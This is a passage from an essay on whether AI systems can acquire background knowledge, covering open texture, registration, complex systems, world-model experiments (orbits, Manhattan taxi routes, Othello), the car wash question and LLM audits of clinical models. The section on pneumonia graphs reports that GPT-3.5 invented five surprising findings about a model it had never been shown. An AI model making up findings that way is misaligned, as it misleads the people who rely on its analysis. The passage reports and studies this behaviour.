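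*Common Sense Is All You Need* (2025) makes a similar reply about the rowboat. A system can learn by trial and error which preconditions tend to fail, and use probabilities for the rest. Someone who has crossed the river a hundred times needs only a fair idea of how often something goes wrong and what it usually is, not a complete list of conditions.

A sense of relevance learned in one setting may still be wrong in another. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) calls this the "prediction frame problem" and claims that current models work only in static, well-defined environments, limited to their original training data. This worry is serious, but it concerns how far learning generalises, which experiments can measure. Dreyfus's regress was meant to show that success is impossible in principle, and it shows this at most for encoded knowledge. The regress also applies to the instructions people write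 for one another, since no manual for a rowboat is complete either. If Dreyfus was right that a skill is not a stock of facts, the regress does not apply to people's skills. But in that case a network's learned responses may not be a stock of facts either, so the regress may not apply to them.

### Open texture

A system that always found the relevant facts might still meet a case that all the facts leave undecided. In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann imagined someone checking the statement that there is a cat next door. He sees the animal, strokes it and hears it purr, but later it grows to a gigantic size or comes back to life after dying. He could call it a cat with extraordinary properties or a member of a new species. Waismann thought that nothing in the way people had used the word "cat" would decide which description was right. Speakers had always assumed that cats don't grow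 gigantic or come back to life, so they had never had a reason to settle the matter.

Waismann called this feature of words *open texture*. In *Open Texture and Analyticity*, Shapiro and Roberts (2019) define a predicate *P* as having open texture if there could be an object *a* for which neither the established use of *P* nor the facts about *a* determine whether *P* applies. More research on the giant cat would therefore not settle whether the word "cat" applies to it. Open texture differs from ordinary vagueness. "Tall" has borderline cases, but people can agree to call a man tall if he measures at least 1.835 metres. They can't settle cases like the giant cat in advance, because they don't know which of their assumptions will fail.

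Waismann argued against the theory that a statement gets its meaning from the observations that would conclusively verify it. *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023) lays out his premises in order. Nobody can describe a thing completely, since there is always some detail to add. Therefore, a definition can't provide for every combination of details, and an observation can't prove beyond all doubt that the definition applies. The middle step is the main one that affects background knowledge. As Margalit puts it in *Open Texture*, no set of rules can determine how to apply an empirical term in all possible situations, because people can't envisage them all. Waismann claimed this for most empirical concepts, but not all.

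Giant cats are imaginary, but a similar problem has already arisen with the word "mother". It used to be safe to assume that the woman whose egg produced a child had also carried the child, but technology has made it possible for these to be different women. A hospital database might have one field for each patient's mother. A doctor asking about inherited disease needs the woman who produced the egg, while a doctor asking about an infection in pregnancy needs the woman who carried the child. If a third woman is raising the child, she is the one who knows about last night's fever. A single field can't identify all three women, and a program trained on the database's older records has been given no examples in which the answers differ.

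Many philosophers make an exception for words such as "gold" that name natural kinds. On the view associated with Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke, "gold" refers to whatever shares the underlying nature of the familiar samples, so scientists can discover whether a strange metal is gold. One of Waismann's examples was a substance that looked like gold and passed every chemical test for it, but gave off a new kind of radiation. Today a chemist could determine whether it was gold from its atomic number. Shapiro and Roberts reply that appealing to underlying nature works only in worlds sufficiently like ours, and only when people are classifying things for science. For example, a cook who groups tomatoes with lettuce and a biologist who groups them with oranges are both right.

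Ben-Yami, in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, criticises Waismann's argument. He thinks that Waismann fails to separate questions about meaning from questions about what people can know, and seems to assume that only definitions draw boundaries. If people also draw boundaries by using a word, the word can have a boundary even when its definition is incomplete. Trained classifiers fit this criticism because they draw boundaries without any definition and would output some answer for the giant cat. But if use and facts leave the case open, the classifier's answer is neither correct nor incorrect, and people could at most adopt it as a proposal.

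Open texture therefore limits encoded, learned and human knowledge equally. More knowledge would not give anyone the right answer, because there isn't one until people make one. According to Shapiro and Roberts, a community can decide the new cases one way or the other, let the word have two senses, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother". A machine could notice that a case is unsettled, and even work out which purposes call for which answer, but people may not want to let it choose for them.

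The argument also does not show how often unsettled cases occur. Waismann expected the objection that gold never emits strange radiation, and answered that it might. That possibility is enough to refute a theory of meaning, but a hospital needs to know whether such cases turn up every day or once in a century.

### Registration

Waismann assumed a world that contains cats and metals, and asked how well words fit it. Brian Cantwell Smith (not the Smith who wrote with Landgrebe), a philosopher who had worked at the computer research laboratory Xerox PARC, thought the division of the world into such things itself needed explaining. In his view, the world is far richer than any description of it, and people and other creatures find objects, properties and relations in it so that they can talk, think and carry out their projects. He called this *registration*. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell,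 in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, quotes him as calling the division into objects "an achievement of intelligence, not a premise on top of which intelligence runs".

A joke of Fodor's shows that the solution to the technical frame problem depends on how the world is divided into properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts his definition of a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while Fodor's fridge is switched on. When he turns the fridge off, every particle in the universe stops being a fridgeon, so the solution can no longer safely assume that actions leave most things unchanged. People ignore fridgeons without a thought, but logic treats "is a fridgeon" as a property like any other, so somebody has to choose the right properties before the solution works.

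Cantwell Smith starts from the claim that every way of registering the world leaves most of it out. Whether an omission does harm depends on what someone is trying to do, and that changes. A system that has only the finished categories can't compare them with what they leave out, so it can't tell when they no longer fit, however many facts it stores under them. Noticing this requires what he called *judgment*, which includes testing one's categories against the world and giving them up when they conflict with it. He contrasted judgment with *reckoning*, the kind of calculation computers already excel at.

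Hauser's review of Cantwell Smith's 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* describes the sort of rule-based program that might suggest boiling a kidney to cure an infection, which would cure the infection but kill the patient. The pneumonia programs that accepted a heart rate of 0 are a milder example.

Cantwell Smith thought better of deep learning than of hand-written rules. According to Hauser, he granted that networks trained on large amounts of low-level data do not have to assume a world of well-defined objects, and that they can register detail too fine for concepts. He objected to reducing that detail to a photo label or a credit score. He also distrusted explanations of a network's output, because putting them into words loses the same detail. The pneumonia project is evidence against him on this point, because the doctors could object to the asthma rule only after a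 program had put it into words.

Mitchell extends the argument to large language models. They learn from text, in which people have already divided the world into things, so she thinks they are "handed the world on a silver platter". She compares what lies beyond their training to what lies outside a museum in a children's book, where the door leading out is marked "Everything Else". Networks that learn from video are less open to her criticism, because nobody has sorted the pixels into objects for them. But Cantwell Smith also required that the difference between getting something right and getting it wrong matter to the system, which would exclude these networks too. Mitchell believes nothing is at stake for any current chatbot.

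It is hard to see why coverage should depend on caring. A program could compare its predictions with what happens, find that one of its categories is no longer useful, and split it in two, all without caring about the outcome. Cantwell Smith could call that reckoning, but it would still meet a hospital's needs. The best argument for his requirement may be that people who care about an outcome check things nobody asked them to check, as the doctors did with the asthma rule. Experiments would have to show whether a machine could acquire that habit in some other way.

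Hauser objects that people often lack judgment too. Racism and sexism rest on categories that people refuse to correct, and both are much older than computers. He adds that deferring to the world may not be enough once algorithms help to shape it. For example, a credit score becomes a fact about someone if banks treat it as one. Cantwell Smith could accept the first objection, since he described judgment as a standard that human thinking should aspire to. But then his argument applies to human knowledge as well as to encoded and learned knowledge. People do sometimes notice a bad category and change it, but this is only a difference of degree unless someone shows that no machine can do the same.

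### Complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, who built a practical system for one narrow domain in 2019, argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that a machine with general intelligence equal to a human's is mathematically impossible. The second edition (2025) extends the argument to large language models.

Landgrebe and Smith base their argument on what they call complex systems, which include the weather, economies and the human brain. The philosopher Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, lists seven features that they attribute to such systems. The parts change over time, and so do the ways they interact. Different kinds of part play different roles, and several physical forces act at once. A supply of energy keeps the system from settling down, its boundary with its surroundings shifts, and small differences at the start can grow into large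 ones. The system is also *non-ergodic*, which roughly means that you can't use an average over many possible cases to predict what will happen in one case over time.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, explain the last feature with a gamble that they take from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average factor is

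½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05

so the average wealth of a large crowd of players should grow by 5% a round. But a player who wins half the time gets each factor equally often, and the typical growth per round is

√(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949

which is a loss of about 5%. If everyone starts with $100, the expected wealth after 100 rounds is about $13,150, and a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52 cents. A few extremely lucky players account for the difference.

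From this Landgrebe and Smith move to machine learning. Training makes a program's average error on n examples small:

training error = (1/n) Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f(xᵢ) is the program's output for example i, yᵢ is the right answer, and the loss measures how far apart they are. This average is a good estimate of the error on future cases only if those cases come from the same distribution as the examples. In a complex system, they argue, the distribution keeps changing, so success in training does not guarantee success on later cases. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), written by a reader of the blog, quotes the book's version of this argument, which is that new behaviour can emerge at every stage from "a constantly changing, evasive distribution".

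The gamble is a poor illustration of this. Its odds never change, so a program given data from a thousand rounds could estimate them and predict that most players will end up with almost nothing. Landgrebe and Smith warn that the example is much simpler than a real complex system, and deny that it shows such systems can be modelled. But in that case, the difficulty comes from the changing distribution, and non-ergodicity by itself proves little. The lack of a guarantee doesn't mean that a program will fail. A model of pneumonia may still work after some changes in hospital practice and not others, and its developers can retrain it on new records.

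Simon separates two arguments from complex systems to the conclusion about machines. One is that people cope with the complex systems around them, while a machine could do so only with an adequate mathematical model, and none is available. Simon doubts that people cope in the required sense. Individuals don't do well against hurricanes or stock market crashes, and their best tools for hurricanes are computer models. If those imperfect models are enough for coping, a machine can use them too. If not, people don't cope either, and a machine could match them without coping.

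He also doubts that good approximations are always impossible. The motion of three bodies under gravity has no general exact solution, yet NASA deliberately hit one asteroid and brought back material from another. But asteroids lack most of the seven features, so these successes are weak evidence that economies can be approximated well.

Landgrebe and Smith maintain that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this intelligence. This is a problem for their own argument because they also insist that the brain is entirely physical. If both claims are true, a finite physical system can cope without an adequate model of its surroundings. They can answer that a computer, unlike a brain, can only run models. But they would still need to show that a machine can't cope by running imperfect models and correcting them as it goes, as people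 seem to do.

The other argument is that no computer can emulate the brain if the brain is too complex to model. Simon replies that "emulate" could mean predicting exactly what something will do or only reproducing how such things generally behave. Forecasters can't predict to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land, but they can build a model that behaves as hurricanes generally do. Copying one person's mind into a computer might require exact prediction, but building an intelligent machine requires at most a general model, and perhaps less, because the machine has to be as intelligent as a human but not as complex. Astral Codex Ten's reviewer adds that the brain does a good deal besides produce intelligence, and that nobody knows how much of it a machine would have to reproduce. In the book's favour, the reviewer notes that biologists have mapped all the connections of a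 roundworm with only 302 neurons and still can't model its behaviour.

Some defenders of machine intelligence rely on general theorems and principles, but Landgrebe and Smith's replies are stronger than these arguments. One theorem is that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs. As they point out, this does not show that training will find the right network, or that the function will stay the same. The physicist David Deutsch proposed the principle that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system. They reply that simulating a brain would require measuring the exact starting state of about 10²⁶ particles and their surroundings, which nobody can do. But people who train language models don't try to simulate a brain particle by particle, so this reply doesn't show that they will fail.

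Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, compare a computer's emulation of the mind to a weather forecast, which captures the weather only in part. The comparison is fair, but people still rely on forecasts to plan harvests and flights. If the argument about complex systems is sound, it proves that coverage will be incomplete, but coverage could still be very high. The argument applies to both encoded and learned knowledge, since both are models. It also applies to human science, because Landgrebe and Smith think that people can't devise the missing mathematics. They exempt only people's practical ability to respond to what comes up.

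In the 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith review well-known tests of language models and find leaked answers and faulty questions, but they concede that a bad test does not prove that an ability is missing. They also predict that machines will fail tests that developers constantly renew and keep out of training, because machines can't cope with word sequences absent from their training material. Taken literally, that claim about word sequences is already false, since almost every long sentence a user types is new and models handle most of them. The prediction needs a way to distinguish a new sentence about familiar things from a new kind of case.

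## Do trained models learn how a domain works or many narrow rules?

How well a model handles a new case depends on what it learned from the old ones. People who expect data to supply background knowledge think training teaches a model how a domain works. Their critics think it more often teaches the model many narrow rules, each of which works for some of the cases in its training data. This is the first point on which the four positions differ. A model's accuracy on familiar cases can't show which kind of learning took place, because both kinds of model can be equally accurate on them.

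### Cows and grass

Suppose someone trains a program to tell whether a photograph contains a cow. The collection has 500 photographs with cows, 480 taken on grass, and 500 without cows, 20 taken on grass. A program that only looks for grass is right about 960 of the 1,000. A program that recognises the shape of a cow but misses 40 partly hidden cows is also right about 960. More photographs from the same source won't distinguish the two programs, just as more hospital records would not have exposed the asthma rule.

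Researchers can distinguish a program that has learned the shape of a cow from one that has learned to look for grass by changing the conditions, for instance by showing both a cow on a beach. They can also test transfer to a related task, such as telling cows facing left from cows facing right. Knowing the shape of a cow will help a program learn the difference from a few examples, but knowing about grass won't. Researchers can also inspect a program's internal representations and check whether its signal for "cow" disappears when they blank out the grass.

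All of these tests can mislead. A program that has learned the shape of a cow may still fail to recognize a cow on a beach because of the glare, or fail at a related task because it had too few examples. A program may also represent the cow's shape internally without using it to produce the answer.

### Planets without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, took their test of transfer from the history of physics. In the 17th century Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. This was enough to predict where a planet would be, but it didn't explain why, and it was no help with other problems. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and the planet:

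F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. The same law covers comets and cannonballs.

The researchers used Newton's laws to simulate ten million solar systems, and recorded the positions of the sun and planets at intervals of a week or six months. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position. It had 109 million weights. On solar systems that were not in its training data, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. (R² measures how much of the variation in the true values the predictions account for, and 1 is perfect.)

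A model that had learned Newton's mechanics would need to keep track of masses, relative positions and velocities, and calculating the force from these is easy. So Vafa and colleagues trained the network a little further, this time to output the force on each planet in our own solar system, with 1% of the true forces as examples. Its forces were poor. They also trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and had a program search for the formula that best described its outputs. For five different samples of solar systems, the search found five different formulas. One of them was

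F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

which doesn't include distance at all. If a planet were twice as far from the sun, Newton's force would fall to a quarter, and this one would stay the same. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the search recovered Newton's law from every sample. They concluded that the transformer behaved as if it had a separate rule for each set of cases.

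Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in domains with much simpler hidden facts. In one, something moves left, moves right or stays put on a line of five positions. A transformer trained on lists of these moves always chose a legal next move. The researchers then randomly labeled each position 0 or 1 and taught the model the labels from a small number of lists. A model that tracks position should give the same label to lists that end in the same place and be able to separate lists that end in different places. On scales where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the transformer scored 0.48 on the first test and 0.68 on the second.

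The other domain was Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing discs on 64 squares. The models trained on 20 million games, after which their top choice of move was legal about 90% of the time. The transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A network of the same design with no training on the games scored 0.71 and 0.84, so by these measures the training did not help.

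One reason may be that a model learns only as much of the board as it needs to predict legal moves. When the researchers trained a model further to output the board, it often misplaced discs in ways that didn't change which moves were legal.

### Kepler's network and Newton's

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the orbit model's failure partly to how Vafa and colleagues encoded positions. Each coordinate went into one of 7,000 bins, and the encoding did not indicate that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. The network had to learn this from the data, and it did so only roughly. Without accurate positions, it could not work out distances or the forces that depend on them.

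Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead of bins, and added random errors to the positions during training so that the network would learn to recover from small mistakes. On simplified orbits, this network predicted positions better than the best version with bins. What it had learned depended on how many past positions it could use:

| Past positions available | Ellipse readable from the network (R²) | Force readable from the network (R²) |
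|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

Two positions a short time apart show where a planet is and how fast it is moving, which is enough to predict its next position with Newton's laws. Two positions are too few to fit an ellipse, but with 100, the network could fit the curve and continue it, as Kepler would have done.

The network with 100 positions also made more accurate long-range predictions, because errors in single positions affected it less. Someone choosing between the two networks by accuracy would therefore have picked the one that used Kepler's method over the one that used Newton's.

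This result gives some support to building in structure, since a simple restriction changed what the network learned. But Liu and colleagues chose to allow two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's laws. Their planets also all orbited suns of the same mass, so the force depended on position alone. And reading the force from a network's internal numbers is an easier test than having it calculate forces for new problems.

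### Taxi routes in Manhattan

An earlier study led by Vafa, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), tested models under changed conditions. The team trained transformers on taxi rides through Manhattan, each written as a starting point, a destination and a list of turns. One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with some random variation, and a third from routes that wandered at random. The third model chose a legal turn 99% of the time, but the street map the researchers reconstructed from its routes was a tangle that looked little like Manhattan.

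The researchers also tested the models with detours. At each turn, there was some chance that they would replace the model's choice with a random legal one. A driver who knows the streets would find another way. The table shows the share of trips that succeeded.

| Trained on | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest routes with variation | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
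| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The models performed almost equally well without detours. When the researchers replaced 75% of the turns with the legal turn the model ranked lowest, even the model trained on random walks succeeded only 51% of the time. They concluded that none of the models had recovered the true street map.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the model trained on random walks. They averaged the network's internal numbers over many visits to each intersection, then compared these averages with those from new rides. The comparison identified the taxi's location at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of the intersections. They could also recover most of the streets. For 89% of the legal moves they tested, they could tell from the internal numbers which intersection the taxi would reach next.

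To find out whether the network used this information, they changed it in the middle of a ride. Say the taxi is at intersection X, one move from its destination, and T is another intersection one move from the same destination but in a different direction. The change was

h → h + 1.5 u(T) − 1.5 u(X)

where h stands for the network's internal numbers, and u for the average at an intersection minus the average over all intersections. In 93% of 200 trials, the network then chose the move that would have been right from T. It never chose that move without the change, and it chose it only 8% of the time when the researchers used random intersections instead. So the map did affect the network's choices.

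The network's routes may have looked so confused because its representations of intersections overlap. It has 4,516 intersections to represent, and nearly all the variation among them lies within 244 dimensions. At most 244 directions in such a space can be at right angles to each other, so activating one intersection partly activates others. The true location normally has the strongest signal, but that signal weakens late in a long trip when the destination is still far away. The network may then confuse one intersection with another and choose a turn that doesn't exist where the taxi is. This situation made up only 0.1% of the training data, but detours create it by repeatedly sending the taxi the wrong way.

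When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the signal for the true location, the share of ordinary test rides with no illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. In their version of the detour test, success rose from 63% to 72%. This supports their explanation, though more than a quarter of the trips with detours still failed. A trip can fail whether the taxi lacks a map or loses its place on one, but more training on long trips might fix the second problem.

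The network also stores intersections close together when they allow the same turns, which makes many of its mistakes harmless. Vafa and colleagues had treated a similar grouping of Othello boards as a sign that a model had not learned the game's true state. This network groups intersections in that way but also has an accurate map.

The good map came from training on random walks. When Beckmann and colleagues examined a network of the same size trained on shortest routes with variation, they could reliably read the locations of only 17% of the intersections from it. Random walks cover streets that a sensible driver would avoid, so predicting them requires more information about the city. This fits the claim that learners need varied experience, although the network did none of the exploring itself.

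### Human concepts and model concepts

Beckmann and colleagues could compare the network's internal map with a real map of Manhattan. No complete description of everyday life exists, so researchers who study large models usually compare the models' concepts with people's. A common method is to present three things, such as a cow, a goat and a telephone, and ask which is the odd one out. The answers to many such questions show which things a person or model treats as alike.

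In 2023, *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* used similar judgements about 30 items to argue the case in its title. Later, larger studies were more favourable to the models. For *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) collected 4.7 million judgements about 1,854 objects from language models and multimodal models. They summarised the answers with 66 dimensions that made sense to people, and the objects formed groups much like those in human thinking. Xinhua (2025) reported that the multimodal models' choices were more consistent with people's.

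*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether LLaMA3-70B, a model trained only to predict text, could supply the word for a description such as "Earth's natural satellite". After 24 examples, it was right about 89% of the time. The researchers then sorted objects into categories such as animals and food using the model's internal representations of their descriptions, and 91% of the objects were placed in the category people had chosen. They also used these representations to predict which of three photographed objects people would pick as the odd one out. The predictions were right 52% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing and a ceiling of about 68% for any model, because people disagree about the answers. The model did worst when people had judged by colour or texture.

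Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) also found a similar gap in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They had four models that are now old (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini) rate some 4,400 words on 18 scales, and compared the ratings with those of individual people. On scales unrelated to the senses or movement, such as how exciting a word is, they found no sign in 16 of 28 comparisons that a model's ratings were less like a person's than another person's were. The same was true in only 4 of 24 comparisons on sensory scales, such as how much people experience a thing by smelling it, and in 2 of 20 on scales for body movements. The two models that had also learned from images were closer to people on scales related to vision.

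Newer models' judgments of similarity also match people's best when the things compared are similar. Ogg, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *A flexible behavioral method for measuring human and artificial intelligence alignment*, asked models to rate how alike pairs of objects were, using a set of 67 objects. GPT-5-mini's ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with people's, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's had 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-5-mini's correlation was 0.86 for pairs from the same category, such as a cow and a goat, and 0.63 for pairs from different categories, such as a cow and a phone. The human ratings came from only eight people, so small differences between models mean little.

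These studies are good evidence that large models divide the world into roughly the kinds that people do, and so have learned part of an ontology that nobody wrote down for them. But a model can also sort things correctly by using superficial clues. Asprino, Basile and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical Analysis of Foundational Distinctions in Linked Open Data*, trained programs to tell kinds of things, such as knives, from individual things, such as Rome. The clues they supplied included the number of capital letters in an entry's name and the words of its description, which often begins with "A" if the entry is about a kind. A program can use these clues to sort encyclopedia entries correctly without learning anything about the things the entries describe.

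Xu, Zhang and colleagues warn that models might not use these representations of concepts when they generate ordinary text. They did find that models whose concepts were organised more like LLaMA3-70B's tended to score higher on tests of language and reasoning, with a correlation of 0.83. But a model's size and training might explain both, so this is weaker evidence than the altered taxi rides.

### Walking to the car wash

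Someone can know what a car and a car wash are without connecting the two. In early 2026 a user of the social network Mastodon told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking. The answer depends on a fact the question leaves out, which is that the car has to be at the car wash.

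*The Model Says Walk* (2026), from March, tested seven models more systematically, with six phrasings of the question and a distance of 100 metres. It measured

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

so that a positive score favours walking. Six of the models favoured walking on all six phrasings, with average scores between 2.2 and 13.8. Even a score of 2.2 makes "walk" about nine times as probable as "drive". Across this and two similar scenarios, those six models gave the right answer to only 9 of 108 prompts. The exception was GPT-OSS-120B, which chose driving on all six phrasings about the car wash and was right on 16 of 18 prompts overall.

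The study then varied the distance and compared the results with a question about going to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense. In both cases the models favoured walking for short distances and driving for long ones. A person would drive at any distance if the car had to be there, but for the models this need only lowered the score for walking by a roughly constant amount. When the researchers hid the distance, every model moved towards driving. The models seem to use a shortcut, "short distance, so walk", that outweighs the purpose of the trip. The test measured each model's preference at the point of answering, without letting it reason in writing first, so it may understate what the models could do with more time.

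*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), also from March, shows how much the wording of the prompt can matter. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with instructions to use STAR (situation, task, action, result), a format from job interviews. With only those instructions, the model recommended driving in 100 of 100 trials and mentioned every time that the car had to be there. With the same instructions inside two longer prompts, it recommended driving in none of 20 trials with one prompt and six of 20 with the other.

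Only two of the six right answers mentioned that the car had to be there, which makes the six less impressive. In five other trials with that prompt, the answer mentioned this but didn't recommend driving. Sonnet 4.6 stated the fact 100 times out of 100 under one prompt, so it had the necessary knowledge, but it often failed to bring it up or act on it. Similarly, the taxi model had a map but lost track of its position on it.

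In July, *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) still gave examples of Gemini and DeepSeek recommending a walk, and attributed the mistake to the prominence of the number in the question. Models released since then may do better, but if they do, it will be hard to know why, because the question became famous. A Hacker News discussion of it drew 943 comments, and text like this may well end up in later training data, as the Winograd schemas may have. Other questions with the same structure would be a fairer test.

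### Small models and large ones

The orbit and taxi models are poor stand-ins for a large language model because each learned from a single kind of record. A network can predict orbits with ellipses, so the orbit model could do well in training without learning about force. A language model trains on physics textbooks as well as tables of positions, and people use it for many tasks. Richens and colleagues' theorem about general agents gives some reason to think that this variety matters.

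Advocates of hand-encoding can fairly claim that high accuracy doesn't prove that a network has learned a sound rule, and that finding out what it has learned takes a lot of work. Finding the map in the taxi model took two years and a detailed analysis, whereas anyone can read a written map. But the model learned that map from examples alone, so training on examples can produce more than narrow rules.

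People who expect data to be enough can cite the same map, and the human-like categories of models trained on text. But the networks trained on shortest routes also did well on ordinary trips despite having learned far less of the city, so good prediction doesn't guarantee that a model has learned how a domain works. Researchers who favour built-in structure or experience can best explain such differences. How the orbit network received its data, and whether the taxi data included wandering, greatly affected what each network learned. But in both cases people who already knew the domain had chosen the data and the design, and it is less clear how to choose them well for everyday life.

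These experiments give little support to the view that no finite stock of knowledge is enough, because the streets of Manhattan and the law of gravity stayed the same throughout, and car washes were already familiar to everyone involved.

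## Can learned knowledge do the checking that people do?

Sonnet 4.6 could state that a car has to be at the car wash and still recommend walking there, so a language model may have the right knowledge and fail to apply it. The doctors in the pneumonia project applied their knowledge when they objected to a rule that a program had learned. The four positions also differ on whether learned knowledge can do this kind of checking. Researchers can test this by asking a language model to review what another program has learned.

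### GPT-4 and the pneumonia graphs

Caruana helped to run such a test on the original pneumonia records. Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs*, worked with OpenAI's GPT-4 in four steps:

1. They trained a model of the additive kind that Caruana had used in 2015, with a graph of each feature's effect on the log-odds of death.
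2. They wrote each graph out as a list of numbers. The list for age, for example, gave −0.467 for patients between 18 and 50 and +0.503 for those over 88, with a range of uncertainty for each figure.
3. They showed GPT-4 one graph at a time, told it to alert the user to anything abnormal, and asked it to summarise the surprises.
4. They gave GPT-4 its own summaries and asked for a ranked list of surprises in the whole model.

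GPT-4 was given the graphs one at a time because the whole model came to 43,592 tokens (words or pieces of words), more than the roughly 32,000 it could take in at once. The longest graph was 2,345 tokens. The table shows some of what GPT-4 reported.

| Graph | What GPT-4 found surprising | Explanation it offered |
|---|---|---|
| Creatinine, a measure of kidney function | Risk falls above 5.0 and again above 10.4 | Few such patients, or more aggressive care |
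| Sodium in the blood | Risk is low at very low levels | Aggressive treatment |
| Heart rate | Risk falls between 170 and 200 beats a minute | Faulty data, few patients or a hidden factor |
| Albumin, a blood protein | Some values are negative, and risk rises up to 2.1 | Errors in the data, or interactions with other factors |
| Systolic blood pressure | Risk falls as pressure rises | None specific to this graph |

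GPT-4's remarks on creatinine and sodium follow the doctors' reasoning about asthma. Its remark on blood pressure is wrong. High pressure does harm over years, but in a patient with a severe infection the warning sign is low pressure, so risk ought to fall as pressure rises from a low level. GPT-4 was right to suspect the albumin data, since according to Lengerich and colleagues, much of the pattern at low levels came from missing values entered as 0. It could not have seen that 91% of the heart rates were 0, because the lists gave the height of each graph but not the number of patients it was based on.

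Lengerich and colleagues do not mention asthma, so their paper leaves open whether GPT-4 would have caught the original rule. Catching it would have meant little, because GPT-4 may have read about the rule in training. The pneumonia records are unpublished, but several papers describe models trained on them. A doctor who had read those papers would be an equally poor test subject. The surprises GPT-4 did report are somewhat better evidence, since it cited particular numbers from the graphs. But the same papers also explain that good care can make a dangerous condition look safe, so GPT-4 may have learned that idea from them.

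Lengerich and colleagues also showed that a language model can easily invent surprising findings. They told GPT-3.5, an older model, only that somebody had modelled deaths among hospital patients with pneumonia, and asked what was surprising. It reported and explained five findings, about age, length of stay, blood pressure, winter and smoking, though it had not been given the model. GPT-4 replied that it could not see any graphs, and offered hypothetical examples.

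### How well GPT-4 read the graphs

The team describes no systematic check of the surprises. In a follow-up, *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues report that one clinician rated the creatinine remark accurate and potentially useful. They also tested whether GPT-4 could read graphs in this form. It read a single value correctly in 64 of 75 attempts and found the largest jump in 27 of 31 graphs, while GPT-3.5 succeeded in 3 of 75 and 9 of 31.

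Bordt and colleagues altered some of the graphs to find out whether GPT-4 was describing them or repeating what it had learned in training. In a model of who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*, they swapped the values for men and women. GPT-4 reported that being male improved the chances of survival, so it was reading the graph. It called the result counterintuitive and suggested that other variables might explain it. A person who knew the history would also have suspected that someone had swapped the labels.

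One answer got past both GPT-4 and its supervisors. When Lengerich and colleagues asked for the average risk of an 82-year-old, GPT-4 took the figure for that age from the graph, 0.29, and converted it into a probability:

e^0.29 / (1 + e^0.29) ≈ 57.2%

The researchers accepted GPT-4's answer of 57% as correct because it had found the right figure, 0.29, and properly converted it from log-odds to a probability. But the graph shows only what age adds to the model's constant, β₀. About 11% of the patients died, which corresponds to log-odds of roughly −2.1. Adding 0.29 gives −1.8, or a risk of about 14%. Anyone who compared 57% with the death rate in the database would have known something was wrong.

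### Planted faults in stroke models

In 2023 Lengerich and colleagues thought it unlikely that language models could explain a neural network directly. Three years later, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra review neural networks and other models by their predictions alone. They used records from a large international trial of stroke treatments, with 25 facts about each patient, such as age, drowsiness and blood pressure. They trained eight models to predict death, or death or dependency, within six months. Then they made 24 altered copies, each with one of these faults:

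- The model understates the risk for some group of patients by 1.0 in log-odds, which turns a risk of 30% into about 14%.
- A known danger appears to protect patients.
- Risk jumps or drops at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before treatment.

A reversed danger looks like the asthma rule. If f(x) is the original model's log-odds for a drowsy patient and f(x₀) its log-odds for the same patient when alert, the altered model outputs

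f′(x) = f(x) − 2[f(x) − f(x₀)]

If drowsiness used to add 0.8 to the log-odds, it now subtracts 0.8.

Astra could make up patients, see what the model predicted for them, and do calculations on the results. The prompt described the three kinds of fault but did not mention that anyone had planted any. Astra reviewed each altered model three times. It found the planted fault in 69 of 72 reviews and listed it first in 68 of those. All three misses were on the same model, in which the reversed factor had the smallest effect.

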